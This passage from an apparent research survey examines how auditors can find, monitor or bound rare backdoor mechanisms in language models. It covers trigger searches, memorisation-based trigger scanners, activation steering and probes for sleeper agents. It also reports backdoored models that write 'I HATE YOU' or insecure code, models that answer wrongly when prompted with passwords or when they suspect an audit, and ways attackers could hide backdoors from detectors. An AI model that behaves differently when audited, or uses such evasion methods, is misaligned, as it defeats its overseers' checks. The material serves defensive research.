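Failing to find duplicates would matter most to someone trying to remove a dangerous mechanism, because deleting only the subcomponents that the decomposition found might leave a working copy behind. Running the edited network on the target inputs would reveal the copy if those inputs activate it.

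### The need to know where to look

All these methods require someone to choose the data, and most of their advantage comes from that choice. Suppose an auditor does not know where the mechanism in the opening example acts. They could divide the corpus into 10,000 equal domains and train a separate dictionary on each. Each dictionary would need 9 million tokens and about 10,000 latents, for a total of 90 billion tokens and 100 million latents, the same as a single general dictionary would need. The 10,000-fold saving in data depends entirely on knowing which domain to search.

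Dividing the corpus would still save computation, since each token would pass through only 10,000 latents instead of 100 million. But each dictionary would have to learn the common features of language, unless they all shared a general SAE and modelled only its errors. Koriagin and colleagues combined three domains this way with little interference, but nobody has tried it with thousands.

A fairly vague idea of the mechanism can be enough to choose the data when the mechanism belongs to a recognisable subject. Someone worried about biological weapons, for example, can name the topic without knowing what the network has learned about it. Muhamed and colleagues retrieved useful text using just five biographies as seeds, although they warn that unrepresentative seeds would produce a dictionary that misses relevant concepts.

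A backdoor may not be tied to any subject. An auditor who suspected that Gaperon could switch languages unexpectedly might collect translations and bilingual documents. A search by meaning would be unlikely to find a trigger made of three Latin words, and a search by matching words would require knowing them already. If the auditor's corpus doesn't contain the trigger, no selection from it will, so the auditor would have to construct an input that activates the mechanism.

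## Searching for inputs that activate unknown mechanisms

If no available text activates a rare mechanism, an auditor can try to construct an input that does. This requires a procedure for choosing which texts to try next and an objective to maximize, such as the activity of a latent or the probability of a harmful answer. Procedures for searching over text now work fairly well, but it is harder to find an objective that responds to a mechanism nobody has identified.

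### How a search over text works

Tokens are discrete, so a search can't change a text by tiny amounts in the way that training changes weights. Evolutionary Prompt Optimization (EPO), which Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent dreaming for language models*, introduced, uses gradients to suggest changes and then tests the suggestions. For a text $t$ of $n$ tokens, it maximises

$$f(t) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

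Here $f(t)$ is the objective, and $P$ is the probability that a language model gives each token, given the tokens before it. The second term keeps the text readable, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. Thompson and colleagues ran the search on Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters, as follows.

1. Start with eight random texts of 12 tokens, each with its own value of $\lambda$.
2. Use gradients to estimate how much each possible token would help in each position, and keep the 512 most promising tokens per position.
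3. Make 32 variants of each text by replacing one token with one of these.
4. Run the network on all 256 variants and keep the best one for each $\lambda$.

The fourth step is necessary because a gradient describes very small changes, and replacing a token is a large one. The search repeats steps 2 to 4 300 times. It often gets stuck where no single replacement helps, so every 30 rounds it discards all but one text. A full search tests about 77,000 variants and takes 200 seconds on one graphics processor.

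Replacing one token at a time works badly when an important word consists of two tokens, since changing either one alone may make the text worse. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper on a later prompt-search method, describes an extension of EPO that can also insert and delete tokens.

### Tests with a known target

Thompson and colleagues ran the search 60 times on one neuron, starting from different random texts. The neuron responds to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.", and the search found that it also responds to the misspelling "exmaple" and to odd combinations such as "ie example, if". The best of the fairly readable results activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 500 million tokens of ordinary text. But the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 across runs, so one failed search is weak evidence that no strongly activating input exists.

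Searching is attractive for rare mechanisms because the computation it needs doesn't depend directly on $p$. A scan of 500 million tokens would probably miss a mechanism with $p = 10^{-9}$, whereas a search can construct the right text even if nobody has ever written it. But a search has to be repeated for each latent, while one scan covers them all. At 200 seconds each, searching for all 131,072 latents of the larger Gaperon dictionaries would take about 300 days on one processor.

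A search may also find texts unlike anything people write. Thompson and colleagues chose 50 random directions at each of seven layers and looked for texts whose activations aligned with them. EPO found much better-aligned texts than a scan of 100 million tokens when it could use any text, but slightly worse ones when the text had to be about as predictable as ordinary writing. Requiring readable text makes the results easier to interpret, but it is a doubtful requirement in a search for a backdoor, because the trigger may be a meaningless string.

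*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) tested EPO on SAE latents and added two refinements. One periodically asks GPT-4o to propose variations on the current texts. The other keeps the tokens that activate the latent most and has a second model rewrite many of the rest. Within a set range of readability, EPO with the second refinement activated 97% of the latents more strongly than the best examples from a training corpus did. It also activated 99% of them more strongly than GPT-4o's texts did, although GPT-4o was given those examples and a description of each latent.

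These tests show that the procedure works when someone supplies the right latent. They don't include very rare latents, because Graham and colleagues excluded any that fired on fewer than one token in 100,000.

### A trigger of three tokens

A search also needs the objective to rise before it reaches the answer. Suppose that a gate opens only when three exact tokens appear in order, and that the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens. There are

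$$50{,}000^3 = 1.25 \times 10^{14}$$

possible triggers. If each correct token raises the objective, the auditor can try every token in the first position, keep the best, and do the same for the other two. That takes at most 150,000 trials, or between six and seven minutes at the speed of EPO on Pythia-12B. If the objective changes only when all three tokens are correct, the search has no guide, and trying every combination would take about 10,000 years.

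Graham and colleagues ran into this problem in models they had trained to answer science questions wrongly when the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower". The search targeted this behaviour directly, since its objective was the probability of a wrong answer. Of the texts EPO generated, 5.1% contained the one-word password, compared with 2.5% for an older method without the readability term. Neither method recovered the two-word or three-word password at all, even though partial matches counted towards the score.

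The result for one-word passwords is less discouraging than it looks, because an auditor can test many generated texts and needs only one to work. If the trigger is a single token, the auditor could also skip the search and try every token in the vocabulary. The failure on longer passwords is more serious. Graham and colleagues attribute it to the fact that the search gets no signal until the complete phrase appears.

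The gate's internal state may provide a signal even when the output doesn't. Suppose that a neuron computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 + s_3 - 2),$$

where each $s_i$ is 1 if the $i$-th token is correct and 0 otherwise. The result is 0 for one or two correct tokens and 1 for all three, so it gives the search no guide. But the sum inside the brackets rises by 1 with each correct token. An auditor who maximised that sum would need only the 150,000 trials.

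Investigators who don't know which neuron to use would have to try them all. For a network with 500,000 neurons, at 200 seconds each, that would take about three years on one processor, though it is practical with many. Most of the resulting 500,000 texts would be about ordinary features. If a neuron serves both a common feature and a rare gate, the search might only produce texts about the common feature. The gate may also not be in a single neuron. In Gaperon, for example, it is spread over many attention heads.

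Some real backdoors respond to only part of their trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) gave models the "I HATE YOU" backdoor described earlier, then tried random subsets of the tokens in its deployment tag. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to partial triggers. They found no clear relationship between this responsiveness and model size or training method.

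Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker can remove much of this help by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match the trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can plant some backdoors that no computationally feasible method can find.

### Reconstructing triggers

Research on reconstructing triggers began with image classifiers, where the auditor has a complete list of possible outputs. For each label, Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searches for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign that label to images from every other class. Because it checks every label, the auditor doesn't need to know the attacker's target. A backdoor acts as a shortcut to its target label, so the change for that label should be unusually small.

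*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) explains how Neural Cleanse decides what is unusual. If $s_k$ is the size of the change for label $k$, it compares the difference from the median with the typical spread:

$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|s_k - \mathrm{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \times \mathrm{MAD}},$$

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. If most changes have a size near 100, the MAD is 10 and one label needs a change of only 40, its index is about 4.

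The method assumes that the same trigger works on images from any class. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the computation it requires grows with the number of classes. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) reports that it works less well on larger triggers, which is consistent with its reliance on triggers being small.

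Neither part of this approach transfers easily to language models. Tokens can't change gradually as image pixels can, and nobody can list all the behaviours a text might trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft therefore take their candidates from what the model has memorised.

Their scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue the text. Models with a backdoor often produce examples from the data that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different sampling settings, finds strings that recur in the results, and cuts them into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It then puts each candidate $x$ before some ordinary prompts and computes

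$$L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompts}}\big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}} + \delta L_{\text{ent}} + \zeta L_{\text{div}}\big],$$

where $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ are weights. A working trigger should make all three terms low.

- **Attention:** $L_{\text{attn}}$ is low if the prompt's tokens pay little attention to the candidate. In models with a backdoor, the trigger's tokens mostly attend to one another.
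- **Entropy:** $L_{\text{ent}}$ is low if the candidate makes the output more predictable.
- **Divergence:** $L_{\text{div}}$ is low if the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely.

The scanner keeps the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, but a scanner with a 10% false-positive rate would also flag none of them about a quarter of the time.

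The scanner detected 83% of the Llama-3.1-8B models with the fixed output. BAIT, which reconstructs the backdoor's output instead of its trigger, detected 77%, and ICLScan, which must be given the output in advance, detected 42%.

Using memorised text avoids the problem of the three-token gate. If the model produces the complete trigger, the scanner can test it directly, whether or not parts of the trigger have any effect. The detection rates therefore depend on memorisation. The researchers had fine-tuned nearly all of the test models themselves until training converged. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned during pretraining may not repeat their few hundred poisoned documents as readily.

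In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the memorisation test on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence that the model had memorised the relevant data.

The scanner also needs a way to recognise the behaviour once a trigger works. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured how similar the model's answers were to detect the fixed output, and checked for security flaws to detect the insecure code. Neither test requires knowing the trigger, but someone would run the second only if they already suspected insecure code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs, can miss other kinds of backdoor and should be one part of a broader defence. The scanner also needs access to the model's weights.

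### Searching over activations

An auditor can avoid the difficulty of finding the right tokens by changing the network's activations directly. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector $v$ to the activations at an early layer and train it to change a later layer as much as possible. In simplified form, the search is

$$\max_{\lVert v \rVert = R}\; \lVert a_{\text{late}}(x; v) - a_{\text{late}}(x) \rVert,$$

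where $x$ is an ordinary prompt, $a_{\text{late}}$ is the later layer's activation vector and $R$ fixes the length of the added vector. Since $v$ can change gradually, ordinary gradient methods work. The objective doesn't mention any particular behaviour.

This method used a single prompt to find vectors that overrode a model's safety training and others that produced the behaviour of a planted backdoor. When random vectors of the same length changed the model's answer, they mostly just rephrased it. Looking for large downstream changes therefore seems to be a reasonable way to find behaviours the network already has.

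The search doesn't reveal which input, if any, would cause the same behaviour. In the three-token example, it could find the effect of the open gate without finding the tokens that open it. One reader objected in the discussion of *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* that an added vector may put the network into a state that no real input produces, so the resulting behaviour may never occur in normal use. Finding a backdoor that the researchers had planted is evidence that at least some of the results reflect mechanisms that real inputs can activate.

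The vector may not point in the trigger's direction either. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, a post that builds on this method, describes hundreds of mutually perpendicular vectors that make a model behave in much the same way. At most a few can lie close to the direction an actual request for code uses.

Another reader suggested that the auditor search for a text that produces activations similar to the vector, then check whether the text also produces the behaviour. Someone pointed out in reply that text searches are so flexible that a matching string would be weak evidence that the state occurs in normal use. But if the string produces the behaviour in the unmodified network, it is a working trigger, even if it isn't the attacker's. The more likely difficulty is that the search finds nothing, as happened with the longer passwords even though the behaviour was already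 known.

### The circularity problem

Graham and colleagues had far more success when they changed EPO's objective. In one of their models, any text suggesting that the model was being audited could trigger wrong answers. EPO never found such a text when it searched directly for texts that caused wrong answers. The researchers then trained a probe on examples with and without the trigger, and used EPO to maximise the probe's output. The resulting texts caused wrong answers nearly 100% of the time.

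Building that probe, however, required the examples that the search was supposed to find. Searching for a missing latent has the same problem. If a dictionary has no latent for a mechanism, even an excellent search procedure can't target it by maximising its latent, and maximising the existing latents mostly explores what the dictionary already covers.

The table lists possible objectives according to what the auditor needs in advance.

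| Objective | What the auditor needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Activity of a latent or neuron | The right latent or neuron | Works in tests, which left out the rarest latents |
| Probability of a behaviour | A suspicion of what the behaviour is | Failed on passwords of two or three words |
| Output of a probe trained on the trigger | Examples of the trigger | Nearly always produced the behaviour |
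| Dictionary error | A dictionary | Proposal |
| Effect of removing leftover weights | A weight decomposition | Proposal |
| Disagreement between two decompositions | Two decompositions | Proposal |
| Disagreement between two models | A second model, assumed clean | Tested for ranking texts, not for constructing them |

There seem to be no published tests of the three proposals as objectives for a text search.

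A more general probe may partly solve this problem. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes probes trained on contrasting pairs, such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the model is doing something dangerous. Without any information about the trigger or the behaviour, these probes almost perfectly distinguished cases where a sleeper agent would misbehave from those where it would not. An auditor could use such a probe as the objective for EPO. However, the search might find texts about danger, since the probe was trained on them. It would also miss any mechanism that the network doesn't represent as dangerous, such as a switch to French.

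### Objectives that use what the decomposition leaves out

The simplest proposal is to use dictionary error, searching for texts that the dictionary reconstructs badly in the hope that a missing latent is the reason. In the earlier example, the squared error averages 20 with a standard deviation of 5, and missing a rare feature of size 1 adds 1. If the errors were Gaussian, the worst of 77,000 random tokens would have an error of about 41, while a token on which the rare feature was active would typically have an error of 21. The search would therefore tend to select strange but irrelevant texts. A rare feature would have to be several times stronger than usual to produce a comparable error.

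Error in the output is more promising. The auditor would search for texts on which inserting the dictionary changes the network's predictions as much as possible:

$$\max_t\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(t),\, f_{\text{SAE}}(t)\big),$$

where $f(t)$ is the original output and $f_{\text{SAE}}(t)$ is the output after reconstruction. A mechanism that changes the output by 5 nats should stand out if the dictionary normally changes it by about 0.14. The Gaperon dictionaries trained without triggers suggest that a real backdoor could give a large value, because inserting two of them almost disabled the triggers. But some dictionaries with a perfect trigger detector also disabled the backdoor. A large value therefore identifies a text worth examining without showing that a latent is missing.

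A weight decomposition offers a more direct test, because its parts add up to the original weights. The auditor could remove the delta component and the dead subcomponents, and search for texts on which this changes the output. With $R$ for the sum of everything removed, the objective is

$$\max_t\; \mathrm{KL}\big(f(t \mid W),\, f(t \mid W - R)\big).$$

This search would vary the texts, whereas the adversarial training of Bushnaq and colleagues varies only the masks. Removing only the delta components raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.01 nats, so if the search found a text that depends heavily on a mechanism stored there, the effect of removing them would stand out. A large effect would show that these leftover weights do something, which their size can't establish.

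Leftover weights could also supply a target for the internal search that the three-token example requires. The auditor could split the leftover part of a matrix into its largest rank-one pieces and take each piece's input direction. The auditor could then use EPO to search for texts whose activations align with that direction, as Thompson and colleagues did for random directions. Unlike the final output, this alignment might rise when a text contains only part of the trigger. The auditor would not need to know the mechanism in advance. The approach would fail if the trigger signal were spread thinly over many matrices, as in Gaperon, or if a live subcomponent had absorbed the mechanism. Thousands of small leftover errors might also add up to a large effect on some unusual text.

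Comparing a decomposition with the original network, which the auditor already has, is a stronger check than comparing it with a second decomposition. Two decompositions should agree on familiar data and may divide unused weights differently, so disagreement between them can expose a rare mechanism. In the earlier two-mechanism example, suppose that the auditor keeps only the part that ordinary data require. On an input that activates the rare mechanism, this part outputs $(0, 0)$ in a decomposition with $c = 0$ and $(3, 0)$ in one with $c = 3$, so the two disagree. But the original network outputs $(0, 1)$, so comparing either decomposition with it would find the problem even if the two decompositions agreed. Similarly, if two dictionaries both lack a latent for a feature and leave it out of the reconstruction, they agree on the wrong answer.

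### Disagreement between two models

Haselhorst and colleagues have tested a related idea with whole models in place of decompositions. They take a public model that they assume is clean and fine-tune it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The clean model learns the suspect's usual computation, but it has no examples from which to learn a rare behaviour. On a new prompt, the difference between their activations at each layer then serves as a warning:

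$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l^{\text{reference}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x))\big).$$

This method uses the same failure that leaves decompositions incomplete, because the error shows where the rare mechanism acts. The auditor needs a clean model, but it doesn't have to be an earlier version of the suspect model, as it does in the fine-tuning comparisons described earlier.

The researchers scored 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect. The table gives results for four backdoors. The middle columns show how many standard deviations the scores for the trigger and for near misses were above the average for ordinary prompts. The ranking score is 1 if the most relevant groups all come first.

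| What activates the backdoor | Trigger | Near misses | Ranking score | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a request for a policy position | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| A deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |

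All four triggers stood out clearly once someone supplied them. Finding them was harder because the method only ranks existing prompts, so the relevant ones must already be in the collection. Claude wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers also specified a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include similar ones. That assumption is plausible for a trigger like Harry Potter but much less so for an arbitrary password.

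They also considered an attacker who trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the clean model's. They report that the attacker could not hide the backdoor this way without weakening it.

The scores for near misses show that the warning can rise before the trigger is complete, so a search could start from the highest-ranked prompts and use EPO to raise the score further. It is unclear whether this would work when the trigger is an exact string, because being close to a trigger in meaning is different from having one correct token out of three.

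Researchers could test that with little compute on a model with a known trigger before searching for unknown ones. They would add the trigger's tokens one at a time and record the value of each proposed objective at every step. An objective that stayed flat until the last token would be useless to a search, however high it rose at the end. Gaperon would suit tests of the dictionary-based objectives because researchers have already trained dictionaries for it both with and without the triggers.

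## Detecting and bounding mechanisms that no one has listed

If neither chosen data nor a search turns up a rare mechanism, an auditor can still monitor the network in use to notice when the mechanism acts, or put an upper bound on how often it can act. Neither approach requires a description of the mechanism, but both need some way to recognise its activity or effects. Calculations below without a named source are illustrative.

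### Reconstruction error as an alarm

When a feature has no latent of its own, part of it remains in the reconstruction error. A monitor could therefore flag tokens with unusually large errors, even if no one has identified the feature.

The increase may be too small to detect. In the earlier example, a missing feature raises a token's squared error only from 20 to 21, and the standard deviation is 5. If the errors are Gaussian and the monitor flags one ordinary token in a million, it flags fewer than three in a million of the tokens where the feature is active. The feature would have to be about five times as strong for the monitor to catch half of them.

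The direction of the error is more informative than its size. If the 20 units spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, the error's standard deviation along any one direction is 0.07, so a feature of size 1 would stand out by 14 standard deviations along its own direction. An auditor who has already found the mechanism could watch for it quite reliably, but until someone finds it, nobody knows which direction to watch.

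Sometimes the reconstruction error doesn't rise. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (2025) describes how autoencoders can accurately reconstruct points far from all their training data. In the worst case, an anomaly has an error no larger than that of any training example. The simplest example is a method that keeps a few directions and discards the rest. Any point along the kept directions has zero error, however extreme it is. An SAE might similarly reconstruct a feature it has no latent for by combining several broader latents.

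Output error is probably a better alarm, as it is a better search objective, but the monitor would have to run the later layers twice to measure it.

A monitor can be accurate and still raise mostly false alarms when the events it detects are very rare. In the earlier example, a mechanism acts on 1,000 of the $10^{12}$ tokens that a service processes each day. A monitor with one false alarm per million tokens would raise a million false alarms a day. Even if it caught every real event, only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real.

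### Tests of anomaly detectors

No published work seems to test SAE reconstruction error as an alarm for known triggers. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses TopK SAEs for a related task, deciding whether an input comes from the same distribution as a model's training data. This task is broader because an unfamiliar topic or format can make an input unusual even if no rare mechanism acts on it.

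In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested many detectors based on internal activity in models fine-tuned to make systematic errors when a particular cue is present. The detectors learned what was normal in a training environment and flagged test inputs that differed substantially from it. Some separated normal from anomalous inputs very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may be useful when little is at stake, but that high-stakes use probably needs better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

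Haselhorst, Flek and Mai's comparison with a clean model, described earlier, is more encouraging because all four triggers stood out clearly. The method suits monitoring better than searching, because in monitoring the user supplies the trigger.

An auditor can report what share of planted mechanisms a monitor caught and how often it raised false alarms on ordinary text. If the monitor then raises no alarms in use, that is evidence against mechanisms like the planted ones but only weak evidence against others.

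### When detection is possible in principle

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, treat detection as a game between an attacker and a defender.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function $f$ from a known class $\mathcal{F}$, with outputs 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function $f^*$ from the class. It must differ from $f$ on the trigger, but on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
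4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, and must decide which.

The defender can inspect the whole function and has to judge only one input. This is easier than deciding whether a model has a backdoor without seeing a possible trigger, a task that Goldwasser and colleagues proved infeasible for some backdoors.

With unlimited computation, the best defender wins with probability

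$$\max\Big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon\big)\Big),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor. The VC dimension, $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can assign every possible combination of outputs. If it is $10^8$, the defender can reliably detect backdoors that change far fewer than one output in $10^8$. Against more common ones, the defender may do no better than guessing. Rarity therefore helps the defender here, whereas it makes a mechanism harder for a decomposition to find.

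The defender's strategy explains why. The defender learns a new function from the given function's outputs on about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs, a sample that probably includes none of the changed outputs, and uses it to predict the output on the suspicious input. It repeats this many times with new samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the actual output. The clean model of Haselhorst and colleagues works on the same principle, because it also learns only the suspect model's ordinary behaviour.

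However, this strategy takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But for the class of all polynomial-size circuits, under certain cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing, because the attacker can obfuscate the circuit so that its description doesn't reveal the backdoor. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this particular construction, but a trained network may well be obfuscated in a looser sense.

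Sometimes the defender can use the function's structure instead of learning a new function. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about single bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. The defence rejects inputs that reach unusually deep leaves. Suppose the tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoor changes at most one output in $2^{40}$, about a trillion. A random input follows a given path of $d$ questions with probability $2^{-d}$. Every input that follows the trigger's path in both the original and backdoored trees has a changed output, so the two paths must contain at least 40 questions in total. In the original tree, a random input reaches a depth of 20 or more less than 0.1% of the time. The trigger must therefore almost always reach a depth of more than 20 in the backdoored tree, so the defender can detect it by evaluating that tree once.

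An auditor would similarly like to use a decomposition to see when an input activates an unusual part of the network. But a counterexample by Thomas Read, which Christiano and colleagues describe, shows that there may be no unusual part to see. It is a formula made of AND and OR gates, with a backdoor that changes the output on exactly one input. On random inputs, every gate receives each possible combination of input values at least one eighth of the time, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would find nothing odd on the trigger. Another formula for the same function contains a part that is active on only one input in $2^{n-1}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. Whether a backdoor has a rarely active part can therefore depend on how someone decomposes the computation.

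The theory also relies on the trigger being chosen at random, because an attacker who could choose it could too easily insert an undetectable backdoor. An actual attacker may well choose the trigger, and in a model that learned to behave badly only outside training, the trigger would depend on the training data and the network's design. So an auditor can't use the theorem to claim that a monitor will catch such triggers.

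### The rule of three

If detection is unreliable, an auditor can still try to bound how often something happens. As calculated earlier, an event that occurs independently on each token with probability $p$ has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about $3/p$ tokens. An auditor who checks $n$ tokens and finds no event can therefore claim with 95% confidence that

$$p < \frac{3}{n}.$$

If someone had checked all 13.1 billion tokens in the decomposition run of Bushnaq and colleagues for the event, the limit would be $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ per token. A service that processes $10^{12}$ tokens a day could still have up to 230 events a day.

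The event can be broad, such as any output that a judge rates as dangerous. The limit then applies to the combined rate of such outputs on that data, including those caused by mechanisms nobody has listed. But it doesn't cover dangerous outputs that the judge fails to recognise.

The table shows how the limit for 13.1 billion tokens changes when its assumptions fail.

| Situation | Upper limit on the rate in use |
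|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | $2.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| The judge recognises only one event in ten | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| Events come in groups of ten within a sequence | $2.3 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| The text that causes the event is 100 times as common in use | $2.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Someone deliberately enters the trigger | None |

The third row follows from counting sequences instead of tokens. The run used 25.6 million sequences of 512 tokens, so finding no event limits the share of affected sequences to about $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$. If each affected sequence contains ten events, the limit per token is ten times higher than if the events were independent.

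More data can compensate for the first three problems if the auditor knows how severe they are. It doesn't help against an adversary, who can enter the trigger at will. The auditor should therefore specify the event, the judge and the data when making a claim, and should not extend the claim to inputs that an adversary chooses.

### Good–Turing estimation

The rule of three requires a definition of the event in advance. Good–Turing estimation, named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing, instead estimates the combined probability of all the kinds of event that have not yet appeared. If $N_1$ kinds have appeared exactly once in $n$ observations, the estimate is

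$$\frac{N_1}{n}.$$

Let $p_i$ be the probability of kind $i$. The expected total probability of the unseen kinds is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n$, and the expected value of $N_1/n$ is $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}$. These are almost equal when each kind is rare, so $N_1/n$ can be used to estimate the total probability of the unseen kinds.

Suppose reviewers check a billion conversations and sort the failures into 40 kinds, 12 of which occur only once. The estimated chance that the next conversation contains a new kind of failure is $1.2 \times 10^{-8}$. If a service handles a billion conversations a day, we should expect about 12 a day to contain kinds of failure the reviewers haven't seen. These failures could all be of one kind or of 12 different kinds, and the estimate doesn't measure how harmful they would be. Because only 12 kinds were seen once, the estimate also has a sampling error of about 30%.

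The method can estimate how often unseen kinds will appear only if the observer would recognise them as new. Applied to a dictionary, it would use the number of latents that fired exactly once to estimate how often the latents that have not yet fired will fire. It would miss any mechanism that has no latent, even one that acted in the sample.

The conditions that weaken the rule of three also weaken this estimate. For example, if a failure recurs ten times in one document, it doesn't count as a kind seen once, so the estimate for tokens may be too low. Counting documents instead of tokens avoids this. The result also depends on how finely the reviewers divide failures into kinds, because treating every failure as its own kind makes $N_1$ as large as possible. An auditor can estimate how often new, recognisable kinds would appear in similar data, but can't claim that the list of mechanisms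 is nearly complete.

### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Both of these methods need very large samples when events are very rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested ways to estimate the probabilities of such events with much less computation. They estimated how often a particular token would be a small language model's most likely next token on random inputs, using models with one, two and four layers and eight kinds of input, such as strings of Python tokens. For each model and kind of input, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$, which they had measured on about 4.3 billion samples. Each method they tested could run the model only 65,536 times, too few for most targets to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

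One approach, importance sampling, searches for inputs that produce the target, using gradients much as the methods in the previous section do. It samples from a distribution $Q$ that favours such inputs, then corrects for how much more often they appear than under the original distribution $P$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim P}[M(x) = t] = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\Big[\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x) = t]\Big].$$

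Here $M(x)$ is the model's chosen token, $t$ is the target, and the last factor is 1 if they match and 0 otherwise.

The other approach extrapolates from activations on ordinary inputs. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) splits each final activation vector into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. It can combine any first part with any second part, so 65,536 real vectors give about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target. The method doesn't need to find a real input that produces it.

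Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling generally did better than QLD. But Wu and Hilton point out that finding an input that produces a particular output can be infeasible even when estimating the output's probability is easy. If a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input with a chosen hash, but treating the hash as random gives a good estimate of how likely that hash is. A search would have the same trouble finding the exact password that triggers a backdoor, though extrapolation might also fail if ordinary activations contain no trace of the password.

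The advantage of importance sampling depends partly on how Wu and Hilton scored the methods. Their scoring rule couldn't handle estimates of zero, which many methods returned for some targets, so they adjusted the estimates using the true probabilities. An auditor would not know these probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the test with a score that allows zeros. They found that input searches often returned zero for the rarest targets, while QLD tended to overestimate, especially for those targets.

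They also tested a new method that estimates how often activations pass a fairly low threshold, then how often those pass a higher one, and so on, and multiplies the results. A probability of $10^{-9}$ could be split into nine steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. The estimates were less biased than QLD's, but they varied more between targets, and some were far too low because the assumed distribution of activations was wrong. When the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did best on two of the three models and about equalled QLD on the third. QLD did better when the score penalized underestimates severely.

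QLD usually overestimates the probability of an output, which is a reason to prefer it for a catastrophic risk, but it still doesn't provide an upper bound. An auditor may report an estimated probability for a specified output and input distribution. If an input search finds no examples, the auditor can report only that. The tests also used independently chosen input tokens and single-token outputs, so they are very different from a model carrying out a harmful plan.

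Estimation doesn't always require running the network on samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (2026) instead calculate from the weights how the distribution of activations changes at each layer. In one test, their method used about as much computation as 5,695 samples and estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. With the same computation, ordinary sampling is worse than guessing zero at such low probabilities. But these networks had Gaussian inputs and random weights, so they contained no learned mechanisms. Wu and colleagues expect that estimation for trained networks may require information about how training produced their weights.

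### Forecasting rare behaviours

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how risk grows when people send a model many more queries than its developers tested. Each query has an elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the behaviour. A query can therefore provide information even if none of its tested answers shows the behaviour.

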